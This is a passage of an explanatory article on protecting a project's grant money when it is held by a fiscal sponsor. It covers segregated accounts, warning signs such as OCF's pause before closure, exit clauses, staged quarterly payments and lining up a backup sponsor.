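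She should also ask where the sponsor keeps projects' money. Mission Local (2025) quotes minutes of a Parks Alliance board meeting that record a complaint about "restricted funds not held in restricted accounts". A separate bank account for each small project may be too much to ask, but the sponsor should at least keep projects' money apart from its own operating account. Paul Vandeventer, who directed another California sponsor, told LAist that a sponsor "should never touch a dime" of a project's money for its own core expenses.

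A pause in accepting new projects can also be a warning sign. OCF stopped accepting them in late 2023, a few months before it announced its closure. However, many healthy sponsors also pause when their staff are busy.

The usual exit clauses should also apply if the sponsor closes. The engineer can ask for at least 90 days' notice and a commitment to transfer her remaining money within, say, 30 days of another charity accepting it. These terms would help in an orderly closure but can't recover money the sponsor has already spent.

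The best protection against that risk is to keep less money with the sponsor. If the funder paid $25,000 each quarter instead of $100,000 at once, and the engineer spent each payment before the next arrived, the sponsor's collapse would cost her project at most about a quarter of the grant. The funder could send the remaining payments to a new sponsor.

The engineer should know which sponsor she would move to if hers closed or lost its charitable status, but she may not be able to sign with it in advance. OCF's agreement did not let a project have two sponsors at once, according to Open Collective's *Fiscal Host Transition*. She can still ask the backup sponsor whether it would take her at short notice, and keep her application, budget and grant agreement ready to send.
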